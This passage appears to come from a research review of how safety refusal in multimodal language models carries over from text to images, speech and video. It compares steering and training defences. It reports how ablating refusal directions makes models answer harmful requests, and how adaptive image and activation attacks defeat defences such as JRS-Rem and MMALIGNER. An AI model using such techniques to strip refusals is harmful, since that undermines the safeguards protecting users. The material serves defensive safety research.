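The plots don't establish this, since separate groups and overlapping groups can both have different means. The first steering result also has a simpler explanation. That vector pointed from the harmful average to the harmless one, so adding it should make the model process a harmful request as a harmless one, which should reduce refusal in a text model. The second vector is stronger evidence for their view, because it pointed from answered to refused harmful requests and should have increased refusal.

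Evidence from another model points the other way. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, computed directions from spoken requests in five models and removed them at one site at a time. They measured the effect on the first token of the answer:

$$G = \log \sum_{t \in R} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in C} e^{z_t},$$

where $z_t$ is the model's score for token $t$, $R$ is a set of words that open refusals, and $C$ a set that opens compliant answers. A higher $G$ means a stronger tendency to refuse. In Qwen2.5-Omni, $G$ averaged 6.85 for harmful speech before any intervention.

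| Intervention in Qwen2.5-Omni | Change in $G$ |
|---|---:|
| Direction removed at the connector | −0.01 |
| Direction removed at layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Direction removed at layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Direction removed at layer 20 | −5.43 |
| Whole encoder output set to zero | −4.7 |

Refusal of speech therefore depended on a direction in the middle and later layers of the backbone. The other four models also showed their largest effects in the backbone. At layer 8, a simple measure separated harmful from harmless speech almost perfectly, but removing the direction there had almost no effect on refusal. The early separation in the Qwen2-Audio plots may matter just as little for refusal.

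Foo and Lee then computed a text refusal direction by giving the same prompts to the backbone as text. Removing this direction at layer 16 while the model processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing the speech direction. Removing the speech direction while the model processed typed prompts had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76. These results are the most direct evidence that a non-text input uses the text refusal mechanism.

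This result comes from one model, and the size of the effect depends on the prompts. The harmful prompts were ordinary commands, while the harmless ones followed fixed templates, so the direction partly reflected the prompt's form. With naturally worded harmless prompts, removing the direction at layer 16 changed $G$ by only −1.79, still far more than removing it at layer 8.

A change in the first token also doesn't guarantee a change in the answer. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but only 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5's, although $G$ fell by similar amounts in all three. Foo and Lee suggest that Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 may have been so likely to refuse at the start that the change made little difference.

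All the main recordings were synthetic voices reading typed prompts word for word. The model may turn such speech into something like an internal transcript, which would then activate the text mechanism. When Foo and Lee paraphrased the spoken prompts, the direction kept 75% of its effect, so transfer doesn't depend on exact wording. This doesn't rule out an internal transcript, because the model could transcribe a paraphrase too. A transcript might omit a speaker's age, tone of voice or background sounds, and the experiments did not test whether harm that depends on these activates the same direction.

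## Does one shared token stream for all inputs close the gap?

Training one network on text and images together does not reliably close the refusal gap. Among models that researchers call natively multimodal, one refuses about nine in ten harmful pictures and another only one in ten. But these models still use a separate image encoder. Researchers have done little safety testing on designs without one, and almost none of it involved looking inside the network.

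### The hope and the doubt

Joint pretraining might close the gap. If a web page shows a pistol next to the word "pistol", the network can use both to predict what comes next, which encourages similar representations of the two. Refusal training on typed requests could then work for harmful pictures too. D'Incà and colleagues applied text refusal directions to pictures, and their results suggest that some shared representation exists even in models with encoders.

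The doubt is that typed safety examples train only what text activates. Suppose a model has three harm features, $h_s$ for text and images alike, $h_t$ for text only and $h_v$ for images only, and computes a refusal score

$$s = w_s h_s + w_t h_t + w_v h_v.$$

A harmful typed request activates the features as (1,1,0), and a harmful picture as (1,0,1). During safety training on typed requests, the gradient for the image weight is

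$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_v} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\,h_v = 0,$$

so $w_v$ stays where it was, while $w_s$ and $w_t$ receive equal gradients. If all three weights start at 0 and training raises those two to 2, the typed request scores 4 and the picture scores 2. With a threshold of 3, the model refuses only the typed request. The picture does activate the shared feature, but half of what the model learned depends on a feature that pictures never activate. How well refusal carries over therefore depends on how many harm features are shared and how much refusal relies on them.

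One fine-tuning experiment supports the doubt. *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) compares safety training on images, on text and on a mixture of both, and finds that images work best in every model tested. Its explanation is that text training changes only the backbone, not the visual pathway, so safety does not transfer between input channels. But the ranking shows only that text training helped less, and some of its effect may still have carried over. The explanation also depends on a separate visual pathway, which a fully fused model mostly lacks.

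### Image codes and raw patches

A model can do without an image encoder in two ways, and they raise different safety problems.

The first is to turn the image into discrete codes that share a vocabulary with the text tokens. *FuseLIP* (Schlarmann, Croce and colleagues, 2025) is a small example that produces embeddings for search and similar tasks and has no refusal behaviour. Its image tokenizer learned only to compress and reconstruct images, without text, so the shared network must learn all the links between codes and words during training.

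In a chat model built this way, typed safety examples would never use the embeddings of the image codes. Developers could include every code in safety training, since their number is finite, but this would not cover every harmful image, because the harm depends on how the codes combine. A single code might stand for a patch of texture, which is harmless on its own.

The second way is to feed in continuous patches, as the 12-billion-parameter model in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) does. The model cuts an image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 6,912 numbers per patch. It maps each patch to the backbone's input space with one matrix multiplication, then adds the patch's position and normalises the result. This step has 35 million parameters and replaces a 550-million-parameter encoder. For sound, the model projects 40-millisecond chunks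 of the raw recording, 640 numbers each, in the same way.

The backbone of such a model has to do the recognition that an encoder would otherwise do. Krojer and colleagues found that image vectors from an encoder already resemble those of partly processed text when they enter the backbone. Vectors from a single matrix multiplication contain little more than colours and shapes, so the model may need several layers to recognise a weapon. If refusal depends on middle layers, as it does in many text models, recognition could come too late to trigger it. But joint pretraining might teach the early layers to recognise objects quickly enough. Researchers don't seem to have measured which happens.

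### Four models labelled native

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* labels four of its ten models natively multimodal and the other six adapted. The table ranks them by how often they refused to answer when given a harmful picture with VISAFE-EVAL's neutral question.

| Model | Label in the study | Harmful typed request | Harmful picture | Harmful text in image |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
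| Qwen3.5-9B | Native | 99.6% | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Adapted | 97.0% | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Native | 94.5% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Adapted | 97.8% | 88.7% | 97.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adapted | 90.7% | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Adapted | 92.3% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Adapted | 85.6% | 56.3% | 72.3% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | Adapted | 90.9% | 55.4% | 87.1% |
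| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | Native | 98.5% | 50.8% | 93.9% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | Native | 79.2% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

The native models refused 60.9% of harmful pictures on average, compared with 68.3% for the adapted models, though they include both the best model and the two worst. The two versions of Qwen3.5-9B are 42.6 points apart, a wider gap than between any two adapted models. One is a reasoning variant of the other, so the way images enter the network probably doesn't explain the difference.

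Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B are the closest comparison between the labels, because they are similar in size and come from the same developer. Qwen3.5, the native model, refused 4.2 percentage points more of the harmful pictures. When the image contained harmful text, it refused 10.6% of harmless questions, compared with 42.9% for Qwen3-VL. Qwen3.5 was therefore better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but it is also a newer generation with other changes in training, so joint pretraining may not be the cause.

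### What the label "native" covers

The developers' own descriptions support the label for some of these models but not for all.

- **Qwen3.5-9B.** Qwen's model card for the base version advertises "early fusion training on multimodal tokens", but also lists the model's type as a language model with a vision encoder.
- **Gemma-4-31B.** Its developers call the whole Gemma 4 family natively multimodal. The 31B model uses a 550-million-parameter image encoder, which stayed frozen during pretraining. Only the 12B model has no encoder, and the neuron study did not test it.
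- **GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking.** According to *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), the developers connected an image encoder to an existing language model, GLM-4-9B-0414, through a small adapter network. By the definition used here, this is an adapted model, although its multimodal pretraining was long, with 120,000 steps.

Moving GLM-4.1V to the adapted group reverses the comparison, raising the native average to 77.8% and lowering the adapted average to 60.0%. Because the result depends on how one model is classified, it can't show whether native training helps.

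An and colleagues use a broader definition of "native" that includes Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, the families to which all six models that the neuron study labels "adapted" belong. They reserve "early fusion" for models that put every input into one shared space without independent encoders.

The neuron study found the same imbalance between text and visual safety neurons in adapted and native models, and concludes that the way developers attach vision is not the only cause. Its silencing results partly support this. Refusal of harmful pictures fell by 14 to 26 points in the adapted models when the text neurons were silenced, and by 9 to 33 points in the native models other than GLM-4.1V. But all ten models have an encoder, so the conclusion may not extend to models without one. The evidence that visual refusal spreads over many directions is narrower still, because the researchers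 could measure this in only four models, all of which they label adapted.

### Models that read images as codes

Chameleon and Emu3 represent images as discrete codes, so they come closer to a real test. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes both in a benchmark of 2,939 harmful requests for models that can interpret and generate images. *UniSAFE* (2026) reports no earlier safety benchmark for such models. The table also includes Janus-Pro, which encodes images differently for interpretation and generation. The last column gives accuracy on ordinary questions about images.

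| Model | Unsafe answers, typed request | Unsafe answers, only the image harmful | Refusals, only the image harmful | Ordinary image questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chameleon | 0.2% | 1.1% | 94.4% | 24.5% |
| Emu3 | 80.8% | 70.9% | 1.1% | 64.3% |
| Janus-Pro | 34.0% | 61.9% | 4.5% | 66.7% |

Chameleon gave very few unsafe answers in either channel, as we would expect if a shared token stream closed the gap. But it also scored lowest on ordinary image questions, where the next lowest vision model in the study scored 49.0%. Peng and colleagues describe its behaviour as indiscriminate refusal. They did not measure refusal of harmless requests, so weak vision could also explain some of the low score. Either way, the low rate of unsafe answers doesn't show that Chameleon recognises harm in images.

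Emu3 rarely refuses harmful text, so it can't be used to test whether refusal transfers from text to images. Chameleon and Emu3 both use discrete codes but behave in opposite ways, so the input format doesn't determine refusal. Peng and colleagues mark Chameleon but not Emu3 as safety-aligned, which suggests that safety training is the more likely reason for the difference. Janus-Pro shows the familiar gap, with nearly twice as many unsafe answers when only the image is harmful, although the benchmark's typed and image requests differ.

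### Joint training can weaken text refusal

Training a chat model to handle images can make it less likely to refuse harmful text requests. Peng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three models that other developers had built on it. The original responded safely to 98.1% of these requests, Show-o2 to 89.4%, Tar-7B to 66.0% and Bagel to 51.4%.

They also measured the probability each model gave to refusal words at the start of its answer, over 630 harmful typed prompts. It was 94.2% for the original model, 17.3% for Tar-7B and about 0.002% for Bagel. The prompts contained no images, so a failure to understand images can't be the cause of the drop.

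These figures are not enough to establish that sharing a network causes the damage. The extra training may have included few refusals, so that the models gradually lost the ability to refuse. Show-o2 also lost much less than the others from the same starting point. The two measures of refusal are inconsistent as well. A judge model found explicit refusals in only 27.3% of the original model's responses, far below the 94.2% suggested by their first words. The judge may have labelled many refusals as safe answers instead, or the list of refusal words may have included common openings. The rise in unsafe answers is more reliable, since it doesn't depend on what counts as a refusal.

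In the models of Xu, Pang and colleagues, vision training barely changed refusal of captions, but images failed to trigger refusal. In Bagel and Tar-7B, part of the text refusal mechanism itself no longer works, so connecting images to it more closely would help these models less.

### What developers disclose about safety data

If refusal doesn't transfer reliably by itself, it matters whether developers include harmful images in safety training, but the developers of these models have published little about this. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* mentions data filtering and "train-time mitigations", but does not say whether any refusal examples contained images. The only refusal data it describes are meant to reduce made-up facts.

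Google DeepMind tested the Gemma 4 models with images and without external safety filters, and reports minimal policy violations at every model size. That includes the 12B model, which has no encoder, so the result is a hopeful sign for this design. However, the report gives no violation rates, and it describes safety tests with text and image inputs but not audio, which three of the five models accept. Qwen's model card does not describe safety data, though a card for a base model might not be expected to.

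### Inside a multimodal diffusion model

No published study appears to have tested a text refusal direction on images in Chameleon, Emu3 or the encoder-free Gemma 4 model. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* provides the closest evidence from model internals. It studies the multimodal model MMaDA alongside two text models, LLaDA-8B and LLaDA-1.5, but uses only typed prompts with MMaDA.

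Removing each model's refusal direction at every layer, position and generation step reduced refusals of harmful requests from 97% to 0% in LLaDA-8B and from 26% to 16% in MMaDA. The share of MMaDA's responses that a safety classifier judged safe also fell, from 50% to 31%. So a direction does influence refusal in MMaDA, but the model refused much less to begin with.

In the LLaDA models, the most effective directions came from particular layers and positions. In MMaDA, directions from many places reduced safety, with no clear pattern. This could mean that refusal is more spread out in a multimodal model, but MMaDA's low starting refusal rate of 26% is a simpler explanation. The researchers discarded harmful training requests that the model did not refuse. If MMaDA refused those requests at the same rate, only about 33 of the 128 were left to compute its direction. The Bashkir and Tajik directions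 failed for a similar reason, since the model rarely refused in those languages.

The study also suggests that researchers would have to look for an image's effect at more token positions in a diffusion model than in an ordinary chat model, where the template markers before a request can't contain anything about it. A diffusion model fills in a masked answer over several steps, and every token can draw on every other, so information about the request can reach those earlier markers too. Directions computed there worked about as well as directions computed at the markers after the request.

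The Gemma 4 family would allow a more direct test, because its weights are public and it includes models with and without an encoder. Researchers could compute a refusal direction from typed requests in the 12B and 31B models, confirm that it controls refusal of text, and then remove it while showing each model harmful pictures that it normally refuses. If a shared stream helps close the gap, removing the direction should stop a larger share of picture refusals in the 12B model, which has no encoder, than in the 31B model. The two models also differ in size and training, so a difference in results would not prove that the encoder was responsible, but the test would be the first internal comparison of the two designs.

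## Can the existing refusal mechanism be extended to a new input?

The existing refusal mechanism can often be extended to a new input, at least for harm that the model already refuses in text. Researchers have made models refuse harmful pictures, videos and recordings far more often by using the mechanism that safety training on text had built. The gains vary widely between models and depend on how researchers count refusals. Some methods also make models worse at answering ordinary questions.

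Developers can correct activations while the model runs, train the encoder and connector so that images produce more text-like activations, or train the finished model to refuse. The table lists the main methods by their original names.

| Method | Input | What it changes | Safety data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMRM | Images | Activations | None |
| ShiftDC | Images | Activations | Harmful and harmless typed requests |
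| JRS-Rem | Images | Activations | 50 refused and 50 answered harmful requests with images |
| MARS | Images, video | Activations | Harmful and harmless typed requests |
| SARSteer | Speech | Activations | 100 harmful spoken requests and 100 harmless counterparts |
| TGA | Images | Training that connects images to the backbone | None with images |
| MMALIGNER | Images | Backbone weights | 200 pairs of typed and image requests |

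All of these methods need access to the model's weights or activations, so only the developer can apply them to a closed model.

### Removing what the image adds

CMRM, a correction from Liu, Shang and colleagues, subtracts the change that a blank image makes to the activations. ShiftDC, from Zou and colleagues, is more selective. It compares the activation for an image with the activation for its caption, and removes only the part of the difference that lies along the direction that separates harmful from harmless typed requests.

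Wei and colleagues turned their removal of the shift towards answering into a defence, JRS-Rem. If a request's normalised shift is above 0.2, the method removes the shift's component $s$ along $\mathbf{d}$, the direction from refused to answered requests, at the first step of generation:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} - s\,\mathbf{d}.$$

In the earlier example, an image moved a typed request from (0,2) to (3,6), and $\mathbf{d}$ was (1,0). JRS-Rem would change (3,6) to (0,6), which keeps the second coordinate and any information it contains about the picture.

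Wei and colleagues compared the three methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first two columns of results show how often the model gave harmful answers to requests that stated the harm in text. The other three columns show scores on ordinary visual tasks, where higher is better.

| Method | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet | ScienceQA | MME |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 84.9% | 81.4% | 32.1 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |
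| CMRM | 74.5% | 48.7% | 15.3 | 45.2 | 679.8 |
| ShiftDC | 72.9% | 45.7% | 30.0 | 64.1 | 1573.0 |
| JRS-Rem | 12.4% | 11.7% | 31.6 | 64.0 | 1754.9 |

CMRM did the most damage, probably because much of what it subtracts is information the model needs to use the picture. JRS-Rem changes only one direction and leaves most harmless requests alone, since their shifts rarely reach the threshold. Setting the threshold to zero reduced harmful answers on HADES by only one more point, to 11.4%, but lowered the ScienceQA score to 59.3.

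The comparison may favour JRS-Rem because its direction came from HADES requests. However, directions from the study's other two datasets gave harmful-answer rates within 1.7 points of the original.

How much a correction harms performance also depends on how researchers implement it. Zhang and colleagues, who developed MMALIGNER, found that CMRM, ShiftDC and two similar methods each lowered the average score on MMBench, another visual benchmark, by 21% to 32%. But the researchers tested simplified versions at a strength of 2, which for CMRM means subtracting twice the average difference between image and text activations. If images had moved activations by 5 along some direction, the correction would leave them at −5 instead of 0. The large losses may therefore be due more to these implementation choices than to the methods themselves.

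JRS-Rem also reduced harmful answers when only the image conveyed the harm, though less reliably in LLaVA-1.5-7B than in the other two models. It isn't obvious why it should work there at all. At any one layer, the corrected activation has the same component along $\mathbf{d}$ as the typed question alone:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}\cdot\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{h}(\text{image},\text{text})\cdot\mathbf{d} - s = \mathbf{h}(\text{text})\cdot\mathbf{d}.$$

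The model might decline even a harmless typed question if the question refers to a picture and the picture is missing. In that case, JRS-Rem would restore a refusal that had nothing to do with harm. Wei and colleagues don't test this, but running the method on harmless questions with the threshold switched off would help to check it.

JRS-Rem has less to correct in newer models. On HADES, it reduced harmful answers from 11.1% to 2.0% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 2.4% to 0.9% in Qwen3-VL-8B, but it also lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's ScienceQA score from 86.8 to 85.3. Wei and colleagues tested the Qwen models only on requests that stated the harm in text. Testing requests with the harm only in the picture would be more useful, because these models fail on them much more often.

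### Pushing the activation towards refusal

D'Incà and colleagues found that a text refusal direction could separate unsafe from safe pictures once they subtracted what all images have in common. They turned this into a defence called Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS). It takes the direction from typed requests, using up to 100 harmful ones that were refused and 100 harmless ones. It also needs a neutral average, which they computed from 128 randomly coloured images, though eight worked almost as well.

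For an activation $\mathbf{h}$, neutral average $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{neu}}$ and unit refusal direction $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$, MARS first computes

$$\mathbf{h}_c = \mathbf{h} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{neu}}, \qquad \mathbf{s} = \max(0,\ \mathbf{h}_c\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}})\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}.$$

It then finds the distance from $\mathbf{h}_c$ to the nearer of two centroids, the averages for accepted and refused typed requests:

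$$r = \min\left(\lVert \mathbf{h}_c - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{acc}} \rVert,\ \lVert \mathbf{h}_c - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{ref}} \rVert\right).$$

If $\mathbf{s}$ is not zero, the new activation is

$$\bar{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + r\,\frac{\mathbf{s}}{\lVert \mathbf{s} \rVert}.$$

The published formula also includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.

Suppose the direction is (1,0), the activation is (3,1) and the neutral average is (2,0). The centred activation is then (1,1), which has a positive component of 1 along the direction. If the centroids are (−1,1) for accepted requests and (2,1) for refused ones, the centred activation is 2 away from the accepted centroid and 1 away from the refused one. MARS therefore moves the activation by 1 towards refusal, from (3,1) to (4,1).

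The size of this push doesn't depend on how far the activation leans towards refusal. An activation of (2.1,1) has a centred value of (0.1,1), and its nearer centroid is 1.1 away, so MARS moves it to (3.2,1). At (1.9,1), the centred value is (−0.1,1), and MARS does nothing. A harmless picture therefore gets a full push even if its activation falls only slightly on the refusal side of the neutral average.

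MARS steers at one layer, selected using only typed requests and the neutral average. Steering at every layer lowered InternVL3.5's score on MMMU-Pro, a difficult visual benchmark, from 36.5 to 18.0. It also removed almost all of Gemma 3's and Molmo2's refusals of unsafe pictures.

The table shows how five models responded before and after MARS. The models had to write captions for pictures and answer harmless questions about harmful videos.

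| Model | Unsafe pictures refused | Safe pictures refused, with MARS | Harmful videos refused | MMMU-Pro score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 1.3% | not tested | 26.5 → 26.6 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 7.3% | 28.8% → 69.2% | 34.8 → 34.8 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 10.3% | 4.7% → 11.9% | 36.5 → 36.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 2.2% | 28.8% → 88.2% | 39.3 → 39.3 |
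| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.6% | 26.2% → 78.2% | 35.6 → 24.5 |

The gain of 59.4 points on video in Qwen3-VL is impressive for a method that uses no harmful images or videos. In InternVL3.5, however, MARS worked well on images but barely at all on video. This may be because a neutral average from still images doesn't remove what videos have in common in that model, but the study doesn't test that explanation.

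Qwen3.5, by contrast, refused almost no safe pictures, but its MMMU-Pro score fell by 11.1 points, and its score on the easier MMMU fell from 50.8 to 38.2. Counting only refused captions would not have revealed these drops. They matter more because Qwen3.5 is the newest model in the comparison.

Refusing to caption a picture is also a questionable measure of safety, since a content moderator may need a description of a violent photograph. The tests on HADES are closer to misuse, because the researchers paired harmful images with a neutral request for instructions. They identified refusals by looking for stock phrases in the answers, and also had Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judge the answers.

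| Model | Refusals | Answers judged safe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 | 17.9% → 59.2% | 37.4% → 82.1% |
| Molmo2 | 17.2% → 95.8% | 41.0% → 97.6% |
| InternVL3.5 | 16.7% → 88.3% | 62.6% → 79.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 62.0% → 98.3% | 92.0% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 65.3% → 99.5% | 91.2% → 99.8% |

In Gemma 3, both measures improved by more than 40 points. In Qwen3-VL, refusals rose by 36.3 points but safe answers by only 7.6, because most of its original answers were already safe. The audit by Yin and colleagues had found a similar difference between the two measures. Phrase matching can also count unsafe answers as refusals. After steering, 88.3% of InternVL3.5's answers were counted as refusals but only 79.8% were safe, so at least 8.5% must have included a stock refusal and still been unsafe.

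MARS can also help models that rarely refuse. LLaVA-1.5-13B refused only 33 of the 100 harmful typed requests, but a direction computed from those 33 raised refusal by 32.1 points on HADES and 28.1 points on unsafe pictures.

### Steering speech with a typed phrase

For speech, Lin and colleagues developed SARSteer, which derives its steering vector from a typed refusal. They gave Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio 100 harmful spoken requests, once with the typed phrase "I cannot assist with that" and once without it, and used the average difference in activations as the vector.

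Adding this vector could also make a model refuse harmless speech. To limit this, SARSteer removes from the vector the ten directions in which activations for harmless spoken requests vary most. For example, if the vector were (3,4) and harmless requests varied mainly along (1,0), only (0,4) would remain. SARSteer then scales the remaining vector to a tenth of its strength and adds it for every request. Unlike MARS, it has no switch that turns the addition off for harmless requests, so it depends on those requests starting further from refusal than harmful ones.

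To measure over-refusal, Lin and colleagues used their pairs of harmful and harmless requests in similar words, such as a question about faking a bank statement and one about getting an official one. They combined the refusal rates for the two sets into a balanced refusal rate:

$$\text{BRR} = \frac{1 + \text{RR}_{\text{harmful}} - \text{RR}_{\text{harmless}}}{2}.$$

A prompt telling Qwen2-Audio to refuse unethical requests raised its refusal rate from 62.0% to 90.0% on harmful requests and from 21.6% to 63.6% on harmless ones, which lowered the balanced rate from 70.2% to 63.2%. On AirBench, a general test of audio ability, the same prompt raised the refusal rate only from 1.2% to 2.6%. Ordinary benchmarks can miss severe over-refusal because their questions don't resemble harmful requests. The evidence that JRS-Rem and MARS do little damage has the same weakness.

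| Model | Harmful answers | Balanced refusal rate | AirBench score, out of 10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6% → 10.8% | 70.2% → 80.0% | 7.43 → 7.53 |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6% → 10.0% | 61.4% → 88.8% | 7.20 → 7.10 |

SARSteer had a higher balanced refusal rate than two defensive prompts in both models. One of the prompts reduced Kimi-Audio's harmful answers on these requests to zero, which SARSteer did not, but its balanced rate was only 52.6%. SARSteer's rate of 88.8% means that Kimi-Audio refused at most 22.4% of the harmless requests. Qwen2-Audio's result is harder to interpret, because a balanced rate of 80% could mean that the model refused 80% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, or 100% and 40%. On a second set of pairs, from AdvBench, Qwen2-Audio's balanced rate fell only from 85.2% to 85.0%.

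Removing the harmless directions seemed to help, since a version without that step reduced harmful answers about as much but had a lower balanced rate. However, the recordings were synthetic. The harm was also in the words themselves, so the tests don't show how SARSteer would handle an ordinary question that becomes risky because of the speaker's voice, such as a child asking how to use a power drill.

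### Aligning images with text during training

Xu and colleagues argue that developers should fix the mismatch when they first connect images to the backbone. Their method, text-guided alignment (TGA), retrieves text related to each training image and uses it to guide the image's activations inside the backbone towards those of text. If an image of a gun produces much the same activations as a description of one, the layers that trigger refusal of the description should also trigger refusal of the image.

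TGA needs no examples of harmful images paired with refusals, which makes it attractive for speech and video, where safety data are especially hard to collect. Xu and colleagues report that it transfers refusal to images and keeps general visual performance comparable to that of other models. Unlike the corrections above, it adds no steps when the model runs. But the developer has to repeat the training that connects images to the backbone, so TGA suits a new model better than one already in use.

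Even perfect alignment could only make a model treat an image as it treats the matching text. In Xu and colleagues' tests with captions, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral avoided a toxic response for about half of the captions about guns, but for only 26.8% of those about pornography and 11.7% of those about blood. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided one for 70.6% of the pornography captions and 33.9% of the blood captions. If LLaVA treated images as it treats these captions, it would still give toxic responses to most of them. TGA would also carry over any over-refusal that the backbone shows with text.

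Making activations similar overall may not be enough either. Suppose a typed request produces (4,10,0), where the first coordinate represents harm, and the matching image produces (0,10,1). Their cosine similarity is about 0.92, yet the image has no harm signal. Training that rewards overall similarity would do little to add one, because the similarity is already high. A loss that gave extra weight to the harm component would address this more directly, but finding that component would require harmful examples, and TGA's main advantage is that it avoids using such examples for images.

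Xu and colleagues analyzed models from 2023 and early 2024. Many newer models train the backbone on images for much longer, which may already do some of what TGA is meant to do. Refusal rates vary widely among those models, which suggests that alignment alone is not a complete solution.

### Training the model to refuse

Zhang and colleagues change the model's weights instead of correcting each request. They had found that harmful requests with images often fall short of a boundary beyond which the model refuses. MMALIGNER trains the model to move these requests just past it. With $\delta$ for a request's signed distance from the boundary, the loss for harmful requests is

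$$L = 0.5\,\log(1 + e^{-\delta}) + 0.05\,\max(0,\delta)^2.$$

The first term pulls requests towards refusal, and the second stops them from going too far. The two terms balance at about $\delta = 1.2$, slightly beyond the boundary. Halving the weight of the second term left refusal almost unchanged but lowered the average MMBench score from 70.7 to 63.8. Another loss keeps activations for harmless requests with images close to their original values. The researchers applied these losses at a single layer, using low-rank adapters (small sets of added weights), and training took about 0.1 GPU hours.

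The table compares MMALIGNER with other kinds of training on LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2 Vision. It shows average refusal rates for harmful requests with images. MMALIGNER's 200 training pairs came from MM-SafetyBench, so VLGuard is the better test of whether the results generalise.

| Training | MM-SafetyBench | VLGuard |
|---|---:|---:|
| None added | 38.1% | 36.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the same amount of data | 67.3% | 53.7% |
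| Connector only | 70.8% | 83.5% |
| Simplified version of DREAM | 91.9% | 96.1% |
| Fine-tuning on a stock refusal | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| MMALIGNER | 99.8% | above 99.9% |

Fine-tuning on a stock refusal was just as effective, but the models then often refused harmless requests too. DREAM, which combines supervised training with learning from preferences, came close to MMALIGNER but took 6.3 GPU hours. The researchers had to reconstruct DREAM without the original code, so the comparison may understate its performance.

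Training only the connector lowered MMBench scores by about 10%. MMALIGNER lowered them by about 1.1% and lowered scores on a second visual benchmark by about 1.6%. It also left refusal of typed requests mostly unchanged or slightly higher. The largest drop was in LLaVA-1.5, where refusal fell from 94.8% to 91.9% on one dataset.

The refusal rates of over 99% are probably too high. GPT-4o mini classified the answers for this comparison, and it was instructed to count those that only described the image or gave generic information as refusals. By that measure, LLaVA-1.5 refused 25.4% of the 772 test requests before training. In Zhang and colleagues' earlier analysis, it refused only six (0.62%) of 972 requests, which included those 772, so the two analyses must have counted refusals differently. In one example after training, LLaVA-NeXT described a security camera instead of explaining how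 to install hidden cameras. This is safer than its original answer, but most people wouldn't call it a refusal.

Over-refusal appears to be low, since the trained models refused at most 3.3% of harmless requests with images. Closely matched pairs like those of Lin and colleagues would be a stricter test.

MMALIGNER's effect survived further training better than that of ordinary safety training. After five passes through 1,000 general visual instructions, models aligned with MMALIGNER still refused 83.0% of harmful requests on average, compared with 44.3% for models whose safety training was supervised fine-tuning. This matters because many developers adapt existing models to their own tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that general training is unlikely to disturb the one direction they adjusted.

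Training on typed requests alone would avoid the need for harmful images. Zhang and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison, but *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* found that safety training on text worked less well than training on images in every model tested. MARS gets large gains from typed requests alone, but it also measures what images have in common and corrects for it, which ordinary training on text doesn't do.

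### Attackers who know the defence

Existing collections of attacks are a weak test of a new defence, because nobody designed them to defeat it. Wei and colleagues ran a stronger test of JRS-Rem on LLaVA-1.5-7B. They assumed an attacker who fully knew the model, the direction and the threshold, and could alter part of the image. On 100 harmful requests, attacks designed without regard to the defence succeeded 79% of the time without it and 12% with it. Attacks designed to defeat JRS-Rem succeeded at most 14% of the time.

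A plausible reason is that the image can shift the model only slightly towards answering without triggering the correction, and a small shift often isn't enough to stop a refusal. But the researchers optimised one alteration for all 100 requests, and an attacker who tailored it to each request might do better. They also tested only one old model.

Zhang and colleagues tested MMALIGNER on all four of their models. Attacks that made small changes to the image succeeded at most 5% of the time. An attacker who could also change activations while the model ran succeeded 20% of the time in LLaVA-1.5, 10% in LLaVA-NeXT, 30% in Qwen2.5-VL and never in Llama 3.2 Vision. Every rate is a multiple of 5%, which suggests about 20 requests per model, so a 5% rate could be a single success. The image attacks used only ten steps of optimisation, so a longer search might find more weaknesses.

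D'Incà and colleagues evaluated MARS on existing datasets, so their results on current models show how it handles known attacks, but not whether it would hold up against an attacker who had studied it. The main results for SARSteer also come from fixed test sets. For MARS, an obvious case to test is when an activation falls on the accepting side of the neutral average, because the method then does nothing.

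A user can switch off a correction that runs alongside an open-weight model. Changes to the weights are harder to remove, but someone who can edit activations can still get around them, as the 30% success rate against Qwen2.5-VL shows.

### Harm from harmless parts

Some requests become dangerous only when the model combines the text with the image. Suppose someone sends a photograph of two cleaning products and asks whether they would clean better if mixed. Neither the question nor the photograph is dangerous by itself, but some cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed.

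Most of the evidence for these defences comes from other cases. JRS-Rem was tested on prompts with the harm in the text or the image, and MARS was tested on unsafe pictures and videos. TGA was based on experiments with pictures of things like guns and blood. SARSteer used recordings that contained the harmful request itself.

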